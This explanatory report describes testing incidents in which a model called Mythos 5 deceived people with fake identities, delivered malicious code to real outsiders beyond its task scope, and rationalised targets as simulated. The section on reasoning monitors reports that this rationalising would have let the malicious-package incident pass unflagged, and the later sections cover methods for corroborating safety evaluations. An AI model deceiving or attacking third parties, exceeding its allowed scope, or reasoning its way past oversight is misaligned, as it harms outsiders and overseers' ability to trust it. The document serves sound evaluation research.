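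Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. That agent also left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore overstate how often the model would have done this without such help.

The incident refutes any broad claim that recent Claude models avoid deceiving and attacking people when they work as agents. It does not refute the narrower finding that models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research, because Mythos 5 was in neither set of sabotage tests and attacking a stranger to complete a task is different from secretly undermining the task. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar gap in its own testing. After discovering that Claude models had attacked real systems during its cyber evaluations, it reported that its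 pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

### Replaying the attack with different facts

During the July run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If it believed this, the problem might be confusion rather than a willingness to harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute tested this explanation by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet access.

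Long tasks can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier steps with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly suggested a simulation. They then added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. In some runs they let the model continue the task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

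Once about four facts were added, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 facts, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in 25 of 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

Mythos 5 therefore gave one answer when asked and acted on another, an unusually clear case of the gap between stated and revealed preference. Facts about the victim had no visible effect, but an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks. The researchers still consider the three remaining attacks worrying, although they note that such a prohibition would normally appear in the user's instructions rather than in a summary.

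Other models showed the same gap less strongly, and its size depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. Only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

When Mythos 5 did conclude that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, even though the year was 2026. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.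 Ordinary mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so the researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it continue the task.

Anthropic found something similar in a different incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result without the task history. The copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the task. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when no task depended on the answer. In this case, though, Mythos 5 did stop once the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

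These replays begin when Mythos 5 has already planned the attack and is about to carry it out, so they resemble the continuation test for sabotage. They show that the model persisted in an attack despite clear evidence of harm, but they don't measure how often it would start one.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside the institute's findings in October, examined the same nine runs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The two investigations agree that Mythos 5 behaved badly, but they are not independent confirmations because both teams worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings with each other. The institute also used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to simulate the tool results and classify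 the models' responses.

### One hundred simulated challenges

To see whether the attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had a stated target and opened with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as a software project's maintainer. They also looked at the explanations models gave in their reasoning for not doing so, and at how often models concluded that their tool results were fake.

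| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking | Stated that tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
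| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but the two scores mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so its score is better evidence of limited ability than of restraint, and it might attack in an easier setting. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

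The result for GPT-6 Astra is the hardest to interpret. The institute first reported in September 2026 that it attacked outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fake, so it may have attacked only because it believed that nobody would suffer. Even so, the attacks went beyond what its instructions allowed, and a model that ignores its instructions whenever it believes it is in a simulation will cause harm when that belief is wrong.

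However, OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, based on the company's own tests, states that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true, since OpenAI's claim summarises many evaluations and the institute tested one kind of attack. The institute's result deserves more weight in judging which model is safer for hacking tasks, but a tester would first have to find out how much of the gap comes from Astra's greater awareness of the simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

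### Better training or better recognition

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in these simulations. They may have better values or be better at recognising a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The newer models raised the possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), this is the main point on which the institute and Anthropic disagree.

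Anthropic has some evidence for the training-based explanation. It found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. This is better evidence than a comparison of old and new models, because Anthropic specifically changed the amount of alignment training. But the result still comes from a behavioural test, and the extra exercises might also have taught the model to recognise such tests.

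Anthropic's own simulation suggests that the improvement is smaller than the table implies. In a hacking challenge that had no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In the institute's challenges, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. Mythos 5 was the worst of the three in both simulations, but the newer models' rates differed widely between them. The difference could come from the lack of a legitimate solution in Anthropic's challenge, from different definitions of harm, or from how easily the models recognised each test. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

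### How far the setup explains the attacks

The July incident was arguably in large part a product of the test conditions. The institute told the agents to break into a network, gave them open internet access and switched off the usual filters. It didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone. The task had an intended solution, but in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. The institute accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It knows of no clear sign that models have done anything similar outside testing, and a few runs under such unusual conditions can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

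The models behaved differently under the same conditions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, while the other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Some of those five may have lacked the ability to attempt such an attack, so the gap may partly reflect ability as well as propensity. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain its behavior. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and it still attacked in replays where the researchers removed the misleading wording and stated explicitly that the maintainer was real.

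The evidence best fits a model that was unusually willing to harm outsiders to complete a task, in a setup that gave it the motive and the means. Switching the filters back on might well have prevented the attack, which would be a good reason to trust the deployed system more than the model without them. But it wouldn't change what the test showed about the model's own restraint.

The model's repeated statements that its targets were simulated are a weak defence. Anthropic at first accepted similar statements in its own incidents, which it described in July as closer to operational failures. It changed its view in September after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' activations. Anthropic also found that its monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident with the malicious package, because the reasoning led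 them to treat the situation as simulated.

Even in real use, models can describe their surroundings as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI detected simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend that testers treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

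## How to corroborate a safety finding

When two tests give the same result for a model, the cause may be the model or something the tests share, such as a question format or a judge. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, addressed it by treating every test as a combination of a property and a method. A researcher measures at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and puts the correlations between all the scores in one table.

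### A table of properties and methods

The table below is an invented example in which a tester has measured sycophancy and deception in 40 models, using a questionnaire, a task with tools, and an attack that searches for inputs that trigger the behaviour. The numbers are correlations between test scores across the models. Those in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two runs of the same test.

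| | Sycophancy, questionnaire | Deception, questionnaire | Sycophancy, task | Deception, task | Sycophancy, attack | Deception, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, questionnaire | (0.70) | | | | | |
| Deception, questionnaire | 0.63 | (0.70) | | | | |
| Sycophancy, task | 0.24 | 0.07 | (0.70) | | | |
| Deception, task | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.28 | (0.70) | | |
| Sycophancy, attack | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.16 | (0.70) | |
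| Deception, attack | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.70) |

To check whether methods agree, the tester compares their scores for the same property. The task and the attack agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55 for both properties. The questionnaire's correlations with them are only 0.22 to 0.24, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero because, with 40 models, that takes a correlation of about 0.31.

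Two tests of deception could agree because both measure general caution, so Campbell and Fiske also check whether the tests distinguish between properties. Scores for the same property from two methods should correlate more strongly than scores that share neither property nor method. For the task and the attack, they do (0.55 against 0.16). Preferably, they should also correlate more strongly than scores for different properties from the same method, which correlate at 0.28 for the task and 0.35 for the attack. The questionnaire fails this second comparison, because its sycophancy scores correlate at 0.63 with its deception scores but only 0.24 with the task's sycophancy scores. Testing a further condition, that the properties relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, requires at least three properties.

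The table also shows method variance. The correlation between sycophancy and deception is 0.63 when both scores come from the questionnaire, but 0.07 when one comes from another method. All six tests are equally reliable, so most of the 0.63 must come from the questionnaire, perhaps because some models are more likely than others to give approved answers. A tester who had only the questionnaire would have concluded that sycophantic models are usually deceptive too.

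Campbell and Fiske describe interviews with 57 people in which attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses had a correlation of 0.64. This looked like evidence of a general attitude to authority, but when one of the two attitudes was measured with a checklist instead, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.08.

Noise also lowers correlations. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities estimates what it would be without noise. For the task and the attack, that gives 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79. For the questionnaire and the task, it gives only 0.34, so noise doesn't explain their weak correlation.

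Two methods can share some sources of error and still corroborate a finding. Suppose one judge scored both the task and the attack, and its leniency towards certain models raised all four correlations between those methods by 0.10. The correlations for the same property would rise to 0.65 and those for different properties to 0.26, so the gap between them wouldn't change. But if the judge overlooked only one kind of deception, only the correlation for deception would rise, and the tester would mistake a shared error for agreement.

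Whether a behavior counts as method variance depends on what the tester wants to measure. For example, a model's tendency to refuse anything suspicious is method variance in a test of deception, but it is the behavior that a test of refusals is meant to measure.

### Applying the table to language models

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two personality questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They repeated this under 1,250 combinations of instructions and short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", and measured how well each model's scores on the two questionnaires agreed. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions gave the most valid results.

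This is a weak test by Campbell and Fiske's standard. They define reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Two questionnaires scored from the probabilities of the answer options are similar methods, so agreement between them is closer to reliability than to validity. The variation also came partly from the self-descriptions, so a high correlation may mostly show that a model plays an assigned character consistently. Serapio-García and colleagues also found that prompts designed to shift a model's personality changed the social media posts it wrote, which is better evidence of a link with behaviour.

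Contreras also used such a table, again to compare two questionnaires, a new one and the 44-item one. The new one barely predicted how people rated the models' replies.

Desai and colleagues adapted the approach to existing benchmarks, 39 of which were about safety. They couldn't build a full table because these benchmarks don't measure every property by every method. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format ranked models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. For example, the rankings from BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for new commercial models. Desai and colleagues caution that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, since two benchmarks may define the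 same concept in different but reasonable ways.

A proposal from May 2026, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, represents each output as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. A tester changes the prompt, for example by paraphrasing or translating it, and measures how far the output moves. The movement is then split into three parts:

observed movement = trait + method + random error.

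If translation changes the outputs a lot and paraphrasing barely changes them, the instability comes from translation and isn't a general trait of the model. Sakhawat and colleagues restrict the framework to tasks where meaning changes gradually, such as expressing political views. They exclude logic, arithmetic and code because changing one character can reverse the result. An agent's commands seem to have the same problem.

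The proposal also falls short of Campbell and Fiske's table because none of its five methods for instability appears under its other two traits, a model's position on an issue and the range of views it covers. Without a shared method, a tester can't make the comparison that reveals method variance, which is between different traits measured by the same method. None of these four studies crosses safety properties with methods as different as a questionnaire, a task with tools and an attack.

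### Estimating how many failures remain

Comparing many models helps a tester choose methods, but it doesn't show how many failures those methods missed in one model. Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, can estimate that number. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team finds 40 different failures in a model, a second team finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, so it seems to find about half of all failures. If its 30 are half of the total, there are 60. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team finds and m is the number in common, then

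estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together, the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 failures, so about ten remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, that estimate has a standard error of about five from chance alone.

The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a failure the first team found than any other failure. This is usually false, because some failures are easier to find with almost any method. The next table shows expected numbers for a hypothetical model with 100 failures.

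| | Easy failures | Hard failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found by the first team | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Found by the second team | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Found by both | 19.2 | 0.8 | 20 |

The teams report exactly the same numbers as before, and the formula again gives 60. But 50 failures remain, not ten. If a and b are the probabilities that each team finds a given failure, and N is the true total, the formula gives roughly

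N × E[a]E[b] / (E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)).

Here the estimate is 100 × 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 60. The estimate is always too low when the covariance is positive, meaning that failures that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests only chat and the other tests only tasks with tools, they may have just two failures in common, which would give an estimate of 600. Counting slightly different wordings of one jailbreak as separate failures also inflates the estimate, so the teams need to agree in advance on what counts as the same failure. Two teams with similar methods should treat their estimate as a minimum. Planting known failures beforehand would show how many each team misses.

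### Official guidance and second tests

The AI Security Institute published its protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. Researchers who follow its checklist choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the tuning data, and report failed attempts. Without a record of those attempts, a second team can't tell whether a successful prompt was the first one tried or the fortieth.

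In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance asking evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. Evaluators should also record the model version and the company that served it, because the same model can have materially different abilities when different providers run it. Two organisations could therefore disagree only because one tested a degraded copy. The Network considers preregistration best practice, which means settling the experiments and drafting the report before work on the model begins.

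According to the guidance, evaluators comparing outputs should score them all the same way, though they may adapt prompts to get the best from each model. This suggests that a tester checking a finding with a second method should keep the same judge at first, so that any difference comes from the method. But the same judge can make the same mistake in both tests, so the tester should then have another judge score both sets of transcripts.

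The guidance mainly covers automated capability tests. It leaves out red-teaming, propensity tests, agents and the interpretation of results, so it offers little help with many of the hardest cases. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

Evaluators can also keep a test hidden from the developer, who then can't train the model to pass it. The Canadian AI safety institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods, but for withholding sensitive datasets and details of jailbreaks. Che and colleagues used a hidden test, in which the AI Security Institute ran an attack whose details they didn't know. Outsiders can't check a hidden test for mistakes, so a separate organisation should inspect it. Hiding a test from the developer doesn't hide it from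 the model. When the AI Security Institute ran an agent in its own test environment, the agent identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A second organisation can catch errors in the first one's software, prompts or scoring. The British and American institutes have tested models jointly, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026. A joint test pools expertise, but where the institutes share methods, it corroborates a finding less strongly than two separate tests would. In a separate test, the second team would receive the claim and the threat model, choose its own prompts and judge, and see the first team's result only after finishing.

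Testers can check their analysis by repeating it with every defensible combination of choices. With three judges, four versions of the judge's instructions, two thresholds for harm and two ways of treating missing replies, the same transcripts give 48 rates. If these range from 2% to 6%, they support the claim that the rate is below 10%, but not that it is below 3%. Zhang found a much wider range by changing only the judge's instructions. Support from 45 of the 48 analyses doesn't make a claim 94% likely to be true, because they all use the same transcripts. Reanalysis also can't reveal a failure that the elicitation method never triggered.

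### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns some of these procedures into commitments. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is for developers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such developers.

Signatories must minimise under-elicitation, match the skills of likely misusers, and minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. Their tests must match the model's expected use, including its scaffolds and tools. If they rely on safeguards to judge a risk acceptable, they must test those safeguards against jailbreaking, fine-tuning or similar attacks. Testing teams must have adequate access, which may include activations, gradients and a version of the model with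 the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched for such evaluators and found none. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep hidden tests secret. In practice, these terms call for more than one elicitation method, but the appendix on evaluations contains no rule for what to conclude when methods give conflicting results.

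### When methods disagree

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues that evidence from different methods usually conflicts and that scientists have no systematic way to combine it. His example is a dispute over how influenza spreads. Clinicians' experience suggested that it spreads only by close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested that it could also travel through the air.

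Stegenga distinguishes inconsistent results, which contradict each other, from incongruous ones, which are hard to compare. If two teams measure the same refusal rate and get 60% and 90%, their results are inconsistent. Results are incongruous if, for example, a model never chooses to deceive on a questionnaire, the same model deceives users in 3% of runs of a task, and a fine-tuned copy scores 0.8 for harmfulness. To combine these results, a tester would need assumptions about how each one relates to the model's behaviour in real use.

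When two methods disagree, a sensible first step is to check whether they estimate the same quantity by matching the requests, the number of attempts and the judge as closely as possible. If each method gives repeatable results and they still disagree, they probably measure different things. The tester should then report the results separately and state what each one shows. For example, prompts may fail to elicit dangerous knowledge that a model reveals after fine-tuning. The prompting result measures the model's safeguards and the fine-tuning result measures its knowledge, so an average of the two would not be a measure of either.

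For a claim about what a model can do, or what a determined attacker can get from it, the worst result should count, because one genuine success shows that the behavior is possible, however many other attempts fail. The international network's guidance similarly suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk and averages for typical performance. But the worst of several estimates tends to be too high. If five methods each measure a true rate of 10% with an independent standard error of three percentage points, the highest of the five estimates will be about 13.5% on average. A tester who needs an accurate rate should check that the successes from the highest-scoring method are real, then repeat that method on new requests.

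Averaging makes sense when the methods estimate the same rate and differ only by chance, or when each covers a different part of ordinary use. In the second case, the average should weight each part by its share of use. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 1% of chats, which make up 90% of its use, and in 11% of tasks with tools, which make up the other 10%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%, whereas a simple average would give 6%. Averaging can't remove an error that all the methods share.

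If nobody can explain why the results disagree, the developer can narrow the claim to the conditions where the evidence is consistent, for instance by saying only that the model refuses in chat. When deciding whether to release the model, the developer would usually be wise to act on the worse result until further tests find the cause, because releasing a dangerous model generally does more harm than a delay.

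### Arguments with several legs

Agreement between methods can also be misleading. According to a disputed case study that Stegenga cites, mesosomes appeared in samples prepared in several different ways, but biologists now attribute these structures to the preparation itself. The same problem arises when a developer combines findings in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

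A safety case can support one claim with several lines of evidence, known as legs. Suppose the claim is that a model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. One leg might be evidence from fine-tuning tests that the model lacks the knowledge, and another might be evidence from red-teaming that its safeguards work. If one leg is unsound, the other may still support the claim. Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood, who study software dependability, have analysed how much confidence a second leg adds. The amount depends on whether the same doubts affect both legs.

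Suppose each leg has a 10% chance of being unsound. If these chances are independent, both legs are unsound 1% of the time. Now suppose that both rely on the same judge to recognise dangerous biological advice, and there is a 5% chance that it can't. Each leg's other problems must then have a probability of about 5.3% to bring its total to 10%. The chance that both legs are unsound is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%.

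With ten such legs, it is still 5%, so testing the judge would do more for the safety case than adding another leg.

A clean result can increase doubt about an assumption that several tests share. Suppose a tester thinks that the judge has a 90% chance of working and that the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A working judge passes safe models and fails unsafe ones, while a broken judge passes every model. After a clean result, the probability that the judge is broken rises from 10% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. The result still makes it more likely that the model is safe, but it weakens any other evidence that relies on that judge.

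Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, warn about the same problem when people combine many studies. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Scheming looks unlikely if the papers are treated as independent. But if all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong together, even if each describes its own uncertainty correctly.

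The warning is mainly about safety research by AI agents, which may make similar errors because they share weights and training. Human reviewers with the same biases and studies with the same methods can also share errors. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much the errors overlap. Kohli's panel of nine language-model judges was equivalent to about two independent ones, which suggests that the overlap can be substantial.

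Checking studies in pairs may not reveal that their errors overlap. Suppose tests A and B are each wrong half the time, independently of each other, and test C is wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong. The errors of any two tests are independent, but all three tests are wrong 25% of the time, twice as often as if all three were independent. The pattern of errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to do something that many earlier studies assumed was impossible, their conclusions could all become invalid at once.

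One response is to rely on fewer studies, which makes shared assumptions easier to track but requires trust in whoever selects the studies. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how results and assumptions depend on one another, with a probability for each link. To draw one, whoever makes a safety case has to write down the assumptions that its lines of evidence share, which other people can then test directly. The diagram will still omit any dependence that nobody has noticed.
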